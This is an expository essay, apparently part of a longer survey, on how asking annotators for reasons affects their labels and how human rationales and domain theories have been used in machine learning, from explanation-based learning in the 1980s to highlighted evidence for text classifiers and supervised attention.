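Shafir, Simonson and Tversky (1993) argued in *Reason-Based Choice* that people look for reasons even without an audience. In one experiment they discuss, students imagined that they had just taken a hard exam and were offered a cheap vacation in Hawaii. Of those who imagined passing, 54% bought the vacation, as did 57% of those who imagined failing. Among students who imagined not knowing the result yet, only 32% bought it, while 61% paid $5 to keep the offer open until they found out. Students who knew the result had a reason to go, either to celebrate passing or to console themselves for failing, but those who didn't know it had neither reason. Similarly, a rater who leans toward A but can't think of a reason might press "about the same" on an annotation form to avoid inventing one.

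Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock's review, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), identifies when having to answer to someone improves judgment. People think more carefully and self-critically if they learn before forming an opinion that they will have to explain it. It also helps if they don't know what the audience thinks, and if the audience is well informed, wants accuracy, cares about how they reached the judgment and has a legitimate reason to ask. People who know the audience's opinion tend to move toward it, and those who have already committed themselves tend to defend what they did. Careful thought doesn't help if the easiest option to defend is the wrong one, as in Simonson's experiments.

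Anyone who designs an annotation form therefore faces a trade-off. Raters who know from the start that they will have to explain themselves may think harder, but their labels may also shift toward whatever is easy to defend. An unexpected question after the choice can't affect that choice, but the explanation is more likely to be a defense of it.

### Choosing and rejecting

The form can also ask raters which answer to keep or which to throw out. *Choosing versus Rejecting* (Shafir, 1993) found that people can give inconsistent answers to these two questions. In one problem, people decided custody between a parent who was average in every way and a parent with clear strengths (a very close relationship with the child, an above-average income) and clear weaknesses (a lot of work travel, minor health problems). Asked who should get custody, 64% picked the second parent. Asked who should be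 denied custody, 55% also picked the second parent. The two figures add up to 119%, but they would add up to 100% if the wording made no difference. Shafir argued that people look for strengths when they choose and for weaknesses when they reject, and the second parent has more of both.

Chandrashekar, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *Accentuation and compatibility*, gave Shafir's eight problems to 1,026 people online. For the seven problems with two options, the share choosing the more mixed option plus the share rejecting it came to:

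| Problem | 1993 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Parent for custody | 119% | 102% |
| Vacation spot | 115% | 96% |
| University course | 110% | 95% |
| Lottery, first pair | 125% | 113% |
| Lottery, second pair | 117% | 119% |
| Ice cream flavor | 117% | 103% |
| Candidate for office | 113% | 80% |

Only the two lottery pairs gave a similar result. The candidate problem and the eighth problem, which had three lotteries, went significantly the other way. Chandrashekar and colleagues found more support for an alternative theory, in which people feel a greater need to justify choosing than rejecting, so all the differences between the options count for more when they choose. Being asked to choose then helps a mixed option if it is the better one overall and hurts it if it is the worse one.

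In *Choosing, rejecting, and closely replicating, 30 years later*, Shafir and Cheek (2024) replied that the descriptions had changed in meaning. "Average working hours" and "reasonable rapport with the child" were neutral in the original pilot tests, but people now rate them as clearly positive, so the parent meant to seem average no longer does. They wrote two new custody problems with updated attributes, and the totals were 128% and 119%. This is good evidence that the effect exists in the custody problem, but changing social norms are a less natural explanation for the reversed result with three lotteries.

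For preference data, the effect matters most when one answer has both a brilliant passage and a bad mistake and the other is just adequate. Asking "Why is the better answer better?" directs attention to strengths, while asking "What is wrong with the worse one?" directs it to weaknesses. Replications are mixed, so it is hard to predict how much the wording would change the labels, but using the same wording throughout a dataset takes no extra work.

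### Defending a choice and liking it more

Giving reasons for one choice can affect later choices. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2014), Johansson, Hall and colleagues repeated their face-swapping experiment and then had people choose between the same faces again. After a swap, people more often picked the face they had originally rejected, and they rated it more attractive at the end of the experiment.

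Strandberg and colleagues (2018) separated the effect of giving reasons from the effect of having one's answers altered. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, 140 people answered questions about political issues, and the experimenters secretly reversed some of their answers. One group only confirmed the altered answers, while another also had to argue for them. Participants corrected about half of the alterations. Attitudes in both groups moved toward the false answers and were still different a week later, but they moved considerably more in the group that had argued. A second experiment with 232 people gave the same results. Participants were arguing for a position the experimenters had picked, not one they already held, so the arguing itself must have contributed to the change.

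If the same thing happens in annotation, saving the label before asking for the reason protects only that label. A rater who has just written that an answer won because of its bullet points may look for bullet points in the next pair. (These studies used faces and political issues, so the size of any such effect on chatbot answers is a guess.)

### When requiring a reason improves the labels

The best evidence for asking people for reasons comes from web search. In *Why Is That Relevant?* (2016), McDonnell, Lease and colleagues paid crowd workers to judge whether web pages were relevant to a search. They collected five judgments on each of 700 pages in each of three versions of the task. In the standard version, workers only picked a rating. In the rationale version, they also had to copy two or three sentences from the page that supported their rating.

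The researchers then ignored the copied sentences and compared only the ratings with those of professional assessors. A single judgment was right 65% of the time in the standard version and 80% of the time in the rationale version. Combining five judgments raised these figures to 86% and 92%. Three combined judgments from the rationale version were right almost 90% of the time, more often than five from the standard version. Workers also agreed with each other more in the rationale version (0.79 against 0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Experienced workers took about the same time with or without the excerpt.

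McDonnell and colleagues suggest that requiring a rationale makes people think more and makes cheating less worthwhile, since finding a plausible excerpt for a random answer takes as much work as doing the task. The requirement would also help by making people read, since the annotators whom de Langis and colleagues tracked skipped parts of the answers. Careless workers may also have tried the rationale version, found it tedious for the same five cents, and left. A data collector would benefit either way, but if much of the gain came from careless workers leaving, the experiment is weaker evidence of how giving a reason changes any one person's judgment.

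The excerpts were also useful. When the researchers kept only the judgments whose excerpts resembled another worker's for the same page, the accuracy of the combined rating rose from 92% to 96%. In the third version of the task, a second worker saw the first worker's rating and excerpt and could overrule the rating. The first worker was wrong 22% of the time, and the reviewer corrected about four in five of these mistakes without introducing new ones.

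Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020), in *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*, analyze the same experiment at greater length, so the two papers are not independent confirmations. They also cite less favorable results. Chang and colleagues (2017) found that asking for free-text justifications did not by itself make image labels more accurate. Drapeau and colleagues (2016) got more accurate labels by having workers justify their answers and then reconsider them, but spending the same money on more labels worked better. Kutlu and colleagues think excerpts do better because anyone can check whether the copied sentences are on the page.

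The results probably differ in large part because whether a page is relevant to a search has a more or less correct answer, while which poster someone likes best doesn't. A worker who looks for a sentence about dog adoption may discover that the page is about pigs, which settles whether it is relevant. Someone who looks for reasons to like a Monet has already seen the whole painting, so looking for reasons can only change how much weight they give each part. If the new weights are worse, there is no fact to correct them.

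Thinking about reasons can make judgments worse even when there is a correct answer. Thorsteinson and Withrow cite a 1999 study by Halberstadt and Levine in which people predicted the winners of college basketball games, and those who thought about reasons did worse than those who went with their gut. Thinking of reasons did not give anyone new information about the games. Looking for a reason seems to help when it makes people examine evidence they would otherwise miss. Asking raters to copy the sentence that contains a factual error should therefore help, while asking them why one of two poems is more moving is riskier.

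### Whether there was a settled preference to change

All of this assumes that the rater had a preference before being asked, but Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that raters often don't. They draw on two older ideas. "Non-attitudes" is the political scientist Philip Converse's term for the answers people give to survey questions when they have no opinion. "Constructed preferences" are those people put together on the spot from whatever considerations are on their minds.

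In the PRISM dataset, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which someone scored an identical chatbot response more than once, with scores that differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They classified 57% of these cases as non-attitudes and 32% as constructed preferences. One person gave "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 as a reply to "Hello". In a second dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful various prompts were. When two prompts meant the same thing, 17% of the pairs of ratings were more than 30 points apart. One person rated instructions for disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

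The 57% is a share of cases the researchers picked for being inconsistent, so it doesn't estimate how many annotations are empty. In PluriHarms, 71% of rating pairs were within 15 points of each other. Ghafouri and colleagues also found that removing the less consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts, because the consistent ones gave higher harm ratings. Some of that may be an artifact, since a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 will look consistent whether or not they have thought about it.

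The 68% agreement in the three-day retest from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* fits several accounts. If every rater had an 80% chance of picking their usual favorite each time, the two choices would agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. They would also agree 68% of the time if raters had a settled preference on 36% of pairs and flipped a coin on the other 64%. Every label contains some information on the first account, but most labels contain none on the second. A third judgment of each pair would not distinguish these accounts, because both predict that all three choices will match 52% of the time. With four judgments, two-to-two splits should make up 15% of pairs on the first account and 24% on the second.

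Asking how strong a preference is may be an easier way to find the settled ones. People still favored the same option in 74% of the comparisons where they had initially called it "much better", against 59% where they had called it "slightly better". With only 75 comparisons, this difference could be due to chance. The researchers excluded the slight preferences when they trained and tested their model.

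If a preference doesn't exist until someone asks about it, a request for reasons can't distort it but can affect which preference forms. It then makes sense to collect judgments under conditions similar to those in which people will use the model. Someone chatting with an assistant seldom explains why they like an answer, while a doctor choosing between two treatment plans may have to justify the choice. But the poster study suggests that some tastes are more settled, since people seem to have returned to theirs within a few weeks.

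### Measuring the effect in a new project

A project can find out what its own question does by leaving a random group of raters unasked.

1. Assign people at random, rather than pairs. A rater who has had to explain one choice will expect to explain the next, so that rater's unexplained choices are not a clean comparison.
2. Have both groups judge the same pairs under the same instructions, and save each label before the page with the question appears. If raters can revise their choice after explaining it, keep both versions.
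3. To separate the effect of writing a reason from the effect of expecting to, add a third group that writes the reason before choosing.
4. Decide in advance what to count. The share of raters who choose the answer on the left will stay near 50% whatever happens. A better measure is how often they choose the longer answer, or the one with more bullet points, or the one that an expert says is correct. Count ties and dropouts too, because the question may drive some people to the tie button and others out of the study.

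For a shift from a share p₁ to a share p₂, the number of comparisons that each group needs for an 80% chance of detecting it, at the usual 5% significance level, is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

Suppose that raters who aren't asked for a reason choose the longer answer 50% of the time, and raters who are asked choose it 55% of the time. Then n = 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.2475) / 0.0025, or about 1,560 per group. Detecting a shift to 60% would take about 385 per group, and detecting a shift to 52% would take about 9,800.

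These figures assume that the comparisons are independent, but judgments by the same rater are not. If each rater judges m pairs and any two of their judgments have correlation ρ, the required n grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 20 pairs per rater and a correlation of 0.05, that factor is 1.95, so each group needs about 3,040 comparisons, or 152 raters.

The groups don't have to be the same size. If a project is already collecting 10,000 independent comparisons with explanations, it needs only about 850 more without explanations to detect the same five-point shift.

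If the two groups' labels do differ and the task has a correct answer, experts can check which group is right more often. If there is no correct answer, the project can adapt the poster study's method. It would show both groups the same pairs again a few weeks later, without asking for reasons, and check whose original labels match their later choices more often. If the group that wasn't asked for reasons is more consistent, the project can train on that group's labels and still use the explanations that the other group wrote.

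## Generalizing from one example with a domain theory

The idea that an explanation can replace many labeled examples goes back to programs of the 1980s that generated their own explanations. Such a program took one example, proved from stored rules that its label was correct, and kept only the features used in the proof. Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli (1986), in *Explanation-Based Generalization*, gave a common procedure for these programs, and DeJong and Mooney (1986), in *Explanation-Based Learning*, criticized and extended it.

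### A box on an end table

The procedure takes four inputs. In one example from Mitchell and colleagues, the program has to learn when it is safe to stack one object on another.

- The *target concept* is what the program should learn to recognize. It comes with a definition: x is safe to stack on y if y isn't fragile or if x is lighter than y.
- The *training example* is a box on an end table. The box is red and has volume 1 and density 0.1. The table is blue. The objects' owners are Bonnie and Clyde.
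- The *domain theory* is a set of general rules and facts. Weight is volume times density, one object is lighter than another if it weighs less, and an end table weighs 5 by default.
- The *operationality criterion* limits the learned rule to terms that are easy to check, such as volume, density, color and whether one number is less than another. Without this limit, the definition of the target concept would already be a correct answer and there would be nothing to learn.

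The program first proves that the example fits the concept. The box weighs 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 and the table weighs 5, so the box is lighter and therefore safe to stack. This proof needs only the box's volume, its density, and the fact that the lower object is an end table, so the program drops the colors, the owners, and even the fact that the upper object is a box.

It then replaces the particular objects and numbers with variables. To do this correctly, it starts from "x is safe to stack on y" and works backward through the proof, determining at each step what has to hold in general.

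| Rule from the proof | What has to hold for x and y |
|---|---|
| Definition of the target concept | x is lighter than y |
| Definition of "lighter" | x weighs w₁, y weighs w₂, and w₁ < w₂ |
| Weight is volume times density | x has volume v and density d, y weighs w₂, and v × d < w₂ |
| An end table weighs 5 | x has volume v and density d, y is an end table, and v × d < 5 |

The last row is the learned rule. An object with volume 10 and density 0.4 weighs 4 and qualifies, whatever its color. If the program had only replaced the numbers in the three facts with variables, its rule would have allowed any object with a volume and a density on an end table, however heavy. Working backward keeps the 5 and finds the condition on v × d. Mitchell and colleagues point out that a program searching for features shared by many examples would have to consider a vast number of simpler features before it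 tried that product.

The learner has a stronger reason to ignore color here than it had to ignore length when the rater said "it was accurate". Ignoring length required assuming that people mention everything that matters. If the theory is true, a proof that never uses color guarantees that color makes no difference whenever the rule's conditions hold. The guarantee covers only those cases. Something that weighs 6 may still be safe on a sturdy table, and the table's sturdiness depends on features this proof ignored.

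### Choosing the right level of detail

DeJong and Mooney objected that the procedure generalizes too little from its one example. If the theory also includes a default weight of 1 for ashtrays, it implies that an ashtray is safe on an end table. But the learned rule doesn't apply to an ashtray of unknown density, because the original proof happened to calculate weight from density.

Their own program learned from stories. In one, John forces Mary into his car at gunpoint, locks her in his hotel room and telephones her father, a millionaire, who pays $250,000 for her release. The call is part of the explanation because the father has to learn what John wants, so the procedure would produce a concept of kidnapping that requires a telephone. DeJong and Mooney stopped the explanation at general patterns the program already had, such as capturing someone and bargaining, so that the concept would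 also cover a kidnapper who sends a ransom note.

People's reasons raise the same problem. A rater who prefers an answer because "it has the right date" might care about dates in particular or about facts of any kind, and the stated reason isn't enough to tell which.

DeJong and Mooney also criticized the operationality criterion because a list of permitted terms can't ensure that a rule is easy to check. Determining whether "2 + 2 = 4" is provable is trivial, but in 1986 nobody could determine whether Fermat's Last Theorem was. Similarly, volume is easy to calculate for a box but hard for an irregular solid. They wanted the criterion to depend on what the system using the rule can do. By that standard, "the more accurate answer is better" is not operational, even if true, for a reward model that can't distinguish accurate answers from inaccurate ones.

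### Whether the program has learned anything

The program could have derived every conclusion of its new rule from the knowledge it already had. *Theory-Based Inductive Learning* (2013) contrasts this with induction, which adds knowledge but can lead from true examples to a false generalization. In *Book Review* (1991), Zito-Wolf notes that researchers had shown explanation-based learning from proofs to be equivalent to partial evaluation, which speeds up a logic program by doing some of its work in advance.

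Mitchell and colleagues accept the point but call it misleading. The rules of chess imply the best strategy, yet someone who has just read the rules can't play well. They also describe LEX2, a program that had the legal steps for solving integrals but no rules for when to use them. After solving ∫7x² dx, it could prove that moving the constant outside the integral helps for any constant times x raised to any power other than −1. It could already solve such integrals by trying steps until something worked, but now it didn't have to search for the first step.

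This reply also explains why the program needs an example even though everything it learns follows from the theory. Mitchell and colleagues consider a program that has to turn a definition of what a cup is for into a description of what cups look like. Without examples, it would have to list every possible design, including many that nobody has made. An example directs it to a consequence of the theory that is likely to be useful.

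### Rules that cost more than they save

If the benefit is speed, the learned rules have to save more time than it takes to check them. Often they don't, as Minton (1988), in *Quantitative Results Concerning The Utility Of Explanation-Based Learning*, pointed out. This became known as the utility problem. Lecture notes from the University of Minnesota Duluth, also titled *Explanation-Based Learning*, give Minton's formula:

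utility = (average time saved × how often the rule applies) − average cost of checking it.

A rule that saves 20 milliseconds when it applies, but applies only 2% of the time, saves an average of 0.4 milliseconds per check. If each check takes 1 millisecond, the program runs faster without the rule.

Minton worked on PRODIGY, a program that plans by searching through sequences of actions. It learned control rules, which tell it which options to choose or avoid at each point in the search. In *A Comparative Utility Analysis of Case-Based Reasoning and Control-Rule Learning Systems* (1994), Francis and Ram derive when such rules slow a program down. Let N be the number of states the program visits without rules, n the number it visits with them, and o the ordinary cost per state. If checking all the rules adds r per state, the rules pay off only if n(o + r) < No, or

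r < o(N − n)/n.

Suppose that rules cut a search from 1,000 states to 100, and that each state takes 1 millisecond to process. The program then saves time only if checking the rules takes less than 9 milliseconds per state, which at 0.05 milliseconds per rule means fewer than 180 rules. With 300 rules and no further reduction in search, it takes 1.6 seconds to solve a problem that took 1 second before it learned anything. The time that rules can save is limited, because the program must at least visit the states on the path to the solution, but each added rule increases the checking time.

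PRODIGY therefore estimated how much time each rule used and saved as it solved problems, and discarded rules that didn't save more than they used. It kept only about 20% of them, according to Zito-Wolf's review of Minton's book. With the remaining rules, PRODIGY solved problems two to three times faster in three artificial domains (stacking blocks, moving a robot between rooms and scheduling machine jobs), close to the speedup from handwritten rules. Minton's tests showed that both discarding rules and simplifying them were critical to this speedup.

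Zito-Wolf was less sure how far the success would extend. Rules that prune a search should help more as problems get bigger, but the data didn't clearly show this. Minton had also arranged the training problems from easy to hard, because simple problems produced better rules. *Why PRODIGY/EBL Works*, a theoretical analysis from 1990, attributes PRODIGY's success to finding nonrecursive explanations, in which explaining one step doesn't require another explanation of the same kind. Whether PRODIGY can find them depends on the domain and how it is encoded. A later paper, *Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules*, changes how a system called Soar learns, so that using a rule provably can't take more computation than the problem solving it replaces.

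### When the theory is wrong or incomplete

Mitchell and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect most real tasks to have a theory strong enough to support a proof. No economic theory can prove why a particular stock doubled in a year. The rules of chess do determine whether an opening move is good, but nobody could complete the proof. A theory can also contradict itself, as when the stacking theory gives an end table two different weights, which may happen if someone measures the table's volume and density.

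Even a weak theory can help a program pick out relevant features. Mitchell and colleagues note that a rough understanding of economics is enough to suggest that a company's cash might affect its stock price and that its president's middle initial probably doesn't. The program then has a plausible explanation, but needs more examples to test it.

A false theory is more dangerous, because the proof looks just as good. An earlier program by Patrick Winston and colleagues defined a cup as an open vessel that is stable and can be lifted, and it used a stored description of a suitcase to explain why a handle makes something liftable. DeJong and Mooney imagined a cup with a suitcase handle over the top, like a small pail. It fits the definition, but it is hard to drink from because the hand holding it is in the way. They proposed that after such a failure, the program should trace the problem to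 the responsible step in its proof, here the one about handles, and restrict the concept there.

*Theory refinement* generalizes this. The program starts with a flawed theory and some correctly labeled examples, and revises the theory until it classifies all of them correctly. *Bias-Driven Revision of Logical Domain Theories* uses this as its condition for an adequate set of revisions. Usually more than one revision would work. If the theory requires a handle and someone labels a conical styrofoam cup as a cup, the program could drop the handle requirement or add a rule that accepts a conical shape in place of a handle. Both revisions fit the example, but only the first would classify an object with neither feature as a cup if it otherwise meets the theory's requirements.

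A neural network can make smaller corrections to a theory. In *Refinement Of Approximate Domain Theories By Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (1990), Towell, Shavlik and Noordewier introduced KBANN, which uses an approximately correct theory to set a network's structure and starting weights. *Combining Symbolic and Neural Learning* explains that the connections follow the rules, so the unit for a conclusion receives input from the units for its conditions. For example, in the rule that something is liftable if it is light and has a handle, each condition could have a weight of 4, with 6 subtracted from the total. The unit's output is sigmoid(2) = 0.88 when both conditions are met and sigmoid(−2) = 0.12 when only one is, so the network begins by approximately following the rule. Ordinary training on labeled examples then adjusts the weights. The weight on handles can fall if many of the cups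 have no handle.

*Training Knowledge-Based Neural Networks to Recognize Genes in DNA Sequences* (Noordewier, Towell and Shavlik, 1990) used this method to find splice junctions, the boundaries between the stretches of a gene that a cell keeps and those it cuts out. Biologists had roughly correct rules for recognizing these junctions, and training corrected the rules.

Sebastian Thrun and Tom Mitchell's explanation-based neural networks, developed in the early 1990s, don't need written rules at all. Their domain theory is a set of networks trained on earlier, related tasks. For each new example, these networks predict the label, and the program calculates how much the prediction would change if each feature changed slightly. These slopes are the explanation, and a slope of zero marks a feature as irrelevant. A new network then learns to match both the labels and the slopes by minimizing

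(label − output)² + μ × Σ(theory's slope − new network's slope)²,

where the sum runs over the features. The factor μ is close to 1 when the theory predicts the example's label well and close to 0 when it predicts badly, so a poor explanation has little influence. (Later penalties on features that people mark as irrelevant work on slopes in a similar way.)

This safeguard can miss a wrong theory, because labels can correct an explanation only on examples where the two disagree. In the earlier example where the accurate answer was always the longer one, the labels determined only the sum of the two weights. Slopes of 2 for accuracy and 0 for length would determine both weights correctly. But a theory that went entirely by length would predict those labels equally well, so it would get the same high μ, and the new network would learn the wrong slopes from it.

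### From proofs to people's reasons

Later methods kept the idea that an explanation picks out the relevant features and so reduces the number of examples a learner needs. Suppose a rule for predicting a label can require each of 20 yes-or-no features to be present, require it to be absent, or ignore it. That allows 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible rules. By a standard bound in learning theory, about 250 random examples are enough to be 95% confident that any rule fitting all of them is wrong less than 10% of the time. If an explanation narrows the 20 features to 3, only 27 rules remain and about 63 examples are enough. However, if the explanation leaves out a feature that matters, the right rule may not be among the 27, and more examples won't help the learner find it.

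Later methods had to do without the proof. If developers had a theory that could prove which of two chatbot answers is better, they could label the pairs without raters. They lack such a theory, so they ask people, whose reasons may be false or leave out something relevant.

If Nisbett and Wilson are right, people's reasons are like these programs' explanations in that they can't include a feature missing from the theory. In that case, the stocking shoppers would not have mentioned position even if asked to explain more carefully.

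DeJong and Mooney did allow people to give the program hints. A program designing a way to turn electricity into light might get the hint "try tungsten", which would make the incandescent bulb easier to find and the neon bulb less likely to be found. The program would still have to prove from its knowledge of physics that the design works, so a bad hint could slow the program down but couldn't make it accept a bulb that its theory gave no reason to expect would light. A reward model trained on a rater's reason has no such domain theory to check the reason against.

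## Training text classifiers on highlighted evidence

A learner that has no theory to prove a reason correct can still use the reason as a hint and disregard it when the labels contradict it. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) tried this with movie reviews in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*. An annotator read reviews labeled positive or negative and highlighted phrases that would persuade someone to see or skip the film, such as "the romance was enchanting". With 1,600 training reviews, adding the highlights raised accuracy on new reviews from 88.5% to 92.2%.

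The labels came from the reviewers' own ratings, and the annotator (one of the researchers) highlighted evidence for someone else's verdict. Because these highlights don't report what drove anyone's choice, confabulation is mostly irrelevant here, and the experiment tests whether good evidence helps a learner.

### Deleting the evidence

The classifier was a support vector machine, which gives each word a weight and adds up the weights of the words in a review, plus a constant. A total above zero means a positive review. Training looks for the smallest weights w that satisfy

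y(w · x) ≥ 1

for every review x with label y (+1 or −1), and it pays a penalty for each review that falls short.

For each highlight, Zaidan and colleagues deleted the highlighted words to make a contrast document, v. The contrast document may still be a positive review, but it should be less clearly positive than the original. (Other methods edit a text until its label reverses.) They therefore added the constraint

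y(w · x − w · v) ≥ μ,

where μ is how much the score has to fall. Falling short of this constraint carries its own, usually smaller, penalty, so training can disregard a highlight that conflicts with the labels.

Dividing by μ gives y(w · (x − v)/μ) ≥ 1, which has the same form as the ordinary constraint. The researchers could therefore add (x − v)/μ to the training set as if it were another review and run standard software. The constant feature, which is 1 in real reviews, must be 0 in these pseudo-examples because it cancels when v is subtracted from x.

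Suppose the training set has one positive review, containing "enchanting" and "soundtrack", and one negative review with neither word. The smallest weights that work are 1 for each word and −1 for the constant. As with accuracy and length, the labels don't show which word matters. If the annotator highlights "enchanting", deleting it leaves "soundtrack", so the difference between the original review and the edited one is (1, 0). With μ = 2, the pseudo-example is (0.5, 0), which requires a weight of at least 2 on "enchanting".

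| Training | Weights ("enchanting", "soundtrack") | Score of a new review with only "enchanting" | Score of a new review with only "soundtrack" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| Labels and highlight | (2, 0) | 1 | −1 |

With μ = 1, the highlight would change nothing because deleting "enchanting" already lowers the score by 1. Zaidan and colleagues chose μ and the penalties by testing values on held-out reviews.

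The new constraint doesn't penalize "soundtrack". The word loses its weight only because "enchanting" now accounts for the label by itself and training penalizes large weights. The method therefore doesn't need to assume that unmarked words are irrelevant. This matters because annotators were told not to go out of their way to mark everything.

The difference x − v plays the same role as the feature difference in the Bradley–Terry formula, so a contrast document acts as the loser in a comparison that nobody had to judge. A developer could delete "15 April 1912" from the preferred answer about the Titanic and train a reward model to score the original higher than the shortened version. But a reward model, unlike the movie classifier, is sensitive to word order, so it might just learn to give low scores to sentences with missing words.

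### Highlights or more labels

Four annotators timed themselves on a sample of reviews. Labeling and highlighting together took three of them 1.6 to 2.4 times as long as labeling alone, and took the fourth 4.5 times as long. They marked between 5 and 11 phrases per review on average. The extra time was usually modest because labeling already required them to read the review and find some evidence.

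Whether highlighting is worth the time depends on what else the annotators could have done with it. The table counts the time to label one review as 1 unit and assumes that highlighting doubles it. The accuracies come from Zaidan and colleagues.

| Reviews labeled | Reviews highlighted | Cost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0 | 800 | 86.9% |
| 800 | 400 | 1,200 | 89.2% |
| 800 | 800 | 1,600 | 89.3% |
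| 1,600 | 0 | 1,600 | 88.5% |
| 1,600 | 800 | 2,400 | 91.7% |
| 1,600 | 1,600 | 3,200 | 92.2% |

Someone with 800 labeled reviews would have trained a slightly better classifier by highlighting evidence in half of them than by labeling another 800, and in half the extra time. Highlighting the other half added almost nothing. For the slowest highlighter, though, highlighting 400 reviews would have taken as long as labeling 1,400 more, and the two approaches would have performed about equally if further labels kept improving the classifier at the same rate. The differences are also small for a test set of 200 reviews, and the researchers did not establish that adding highlights helped significantly more than adding reviews.

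Marking every piece of evidence in a text takes longer than marking only some of it. For *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets with human highlights, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) paid people to mark all the evidence in some of the texts, which took about 5 minutes for a movie review and 31 minutes for a medical article.

Extra labels helped more than highlights in a much larger comparison. Metzner, Gao and colleagues (*Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability...*, 2025) trained models to identify the site of a cancer from pathology reports. They started with 87,252 labeled reports. Adding 96,679 highlights as separate short training examples raised accuracy from 88.5% to 88.8%. Adding the same number of labeled reports instead raised it to 90.3%, and they advise labeling more reports if accuracy is the goal. However, they matched highlights and reports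 by number, not by the time needed to produce them. The average highlight was 14 words from a report of nearly 600, so a specialist who has just read a report can presumably highlight it much faster than they can read and label another. Highlights also came closer to matching extra reports in a second model when rare cancers counted as much as common ones. The score rose from 0.597 to 0.617 with highlights and to 0.625 with extra reports.

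Contrast documents don't always help much either. Abedin, Ng and Khan (2011), in *Learning Cause Identifiers from Annotator Rationales*, classified the causes of aviation incidents. Contrast documents raised their classifier's F-score only from 42.2 to 43.2. The F-score combines the share of true causes the classifier finds with the share of its answers that are right. Examples containing only a highlight raised the score to 49.0. With these examples, the classifier found 73% of the true causes, up from 36%, but the share of its answers that were right fell from 51% to 37%. The extra examples were all positive, so some of the gain may have come from the classifier naming causes more readily.

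### Modeling how an annotator highlights

The four annotators of movie reviews differed mainly in how much they marked. For the annotator who marked the least, 91% of highlighted phrases shared at least one word with someone else's highlights, compared with 76% for the one who marked the most. The annotators occasionally disagreed about what a phrase was evidence for. One used "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together" to support a positive label, and another highlighted part of it to support a negative one.

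If a thorough annotator skips a word, the word probably doesn't matter much. A sparing annotator may have skipped it because three other phrases had already made the case. Zaidan and Eisner (2008), in *Modeling Annotators*, built this distinction into training by choosing parameters to maximize, over all reviews,

P(label | review, θ) × P(highlights | review, label, θ, φ).

Here θ contains the word weights that classify reviews, and φ describes one annotator's style. The second factor also depends on θ, so training favors word weights that would explain why the annotator marked those words. After training, classifying new reviews requires only the first factor.

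Some style parameters measure how strongly a word's weight affects its chance of being highlighted. The others describe highlighting habits that don't depend on θ, such as how often the annotator starts a highlight and whether it ends at a comma. The model can therefore attribute some highlighted words to the annotator's habit of marking whole phrases, so "the" doesn't gain weight for appearing in "the romance was enchanting". The researchers left out any parameter for the annotator's fondness for a particular word like "great", because the model could then have accounted for the highlights without changing θ.

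In the fitted model for the original annotator, the weight on "succeeds" made its odds of being highlighted 7 times those of a neutral word. If the same factor held for two annotators who highlight 17% and 2% of neutral words, they would highlight "succeeds" 59% and 12.5% of the time, respectively.

| | Thorough annotator | Sparing annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Word highlighted: evidence that it matters | 3.5 to 1 | 6.3 to 1 |
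| Word skipped: evidence that it doesn't | 2.0 to 1 | 1.1 to 1 |

A highlight from an annotator who highlights sparingly is more informative, while a word that annotator skips gives the learner almost no information. Projects can use this approach to estimate what it means when each rater leaves something unmarked, instead of assuming it.

With 100 training reviews from each of four annotators, the highlights raised accuracy by 3 to 6 points, compared with 1 to 3 points for contrast documents. Using one annotator's style parameters to interpret another's highlights lowered accuracy in 11 of 12 combinations, usually by 2 or 3 points. One point equals only two test reviews, so the consistency is more convincing than any single difference. With 1,600 reviews from the original annotator, the two methods did not differ significantly.

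### Supervised attention

Many neural networks compute attention weights, which determine how much each word or sentence contributes to the network's representation of a text. Normally the network learns these weights from the labels. *Rationale-Augmented Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification* (Zhang, Marshall and Wallace, 2016) used highlights to train these weights directly, which the paper called supervised attention.

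They first trained a network to predict whether each sentence was evidence for a positive label, a negative label, or neither. They then represented a document as the sum of its sentences, each multiplied by the larger of its two evidence probabilities, and trained a classifier on that sum. On the movie reviews, accuracy was 87.1% when every sentence counted equally, 86.7% when the network learned how much to weight each sentence from the labels, and 90.4% when it learned this from highlights. They also tested the method on four sets of medical articles, where the task was to judge whether a clinical trial had guarded against various biases. These articles averaged about 300 sentences, and most had no highlighted sentences. Learning the weights from highlights still beat learning them from labels by 2.2 to 6.3 points, probably because it is hard to learn from labels alone which one of 300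 sentences is relevant.

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, already compute attention between words, so researchers now often add a penalty to the usual loss:

loss = label loss + α × mean squared difference between attention and highlights.

*Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) applies this penalty only to posts labeled offensive or hateful, since a harmless post has nothing to highlight. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) compares versions that merge annotators' highlights into one answer with versions that preserve their disagreements. *Less Is Moral* (2026) is closer to the 2016 design, in that one part of the network predicts the highlighted words and a classifier weights words accordingly. It also penalizes different predictions for neighboring words, because people highlight phrases. Zaidan and Eisner's style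 parameters had already built in this observation.

A transformer can put all of its attention on the highlighted words and still base its answer on the others, because by the time it computes its final attention weights, its representation of each word has absorbed information from the surrounding words. DeYoung and colleagues cite a series of studies in which attention weights were poor guides to what a network had relied on. They propose deleting the supposed evidence and measuring how far the predicted probability of the label falls, which uses the contrast document for testing rather than training.

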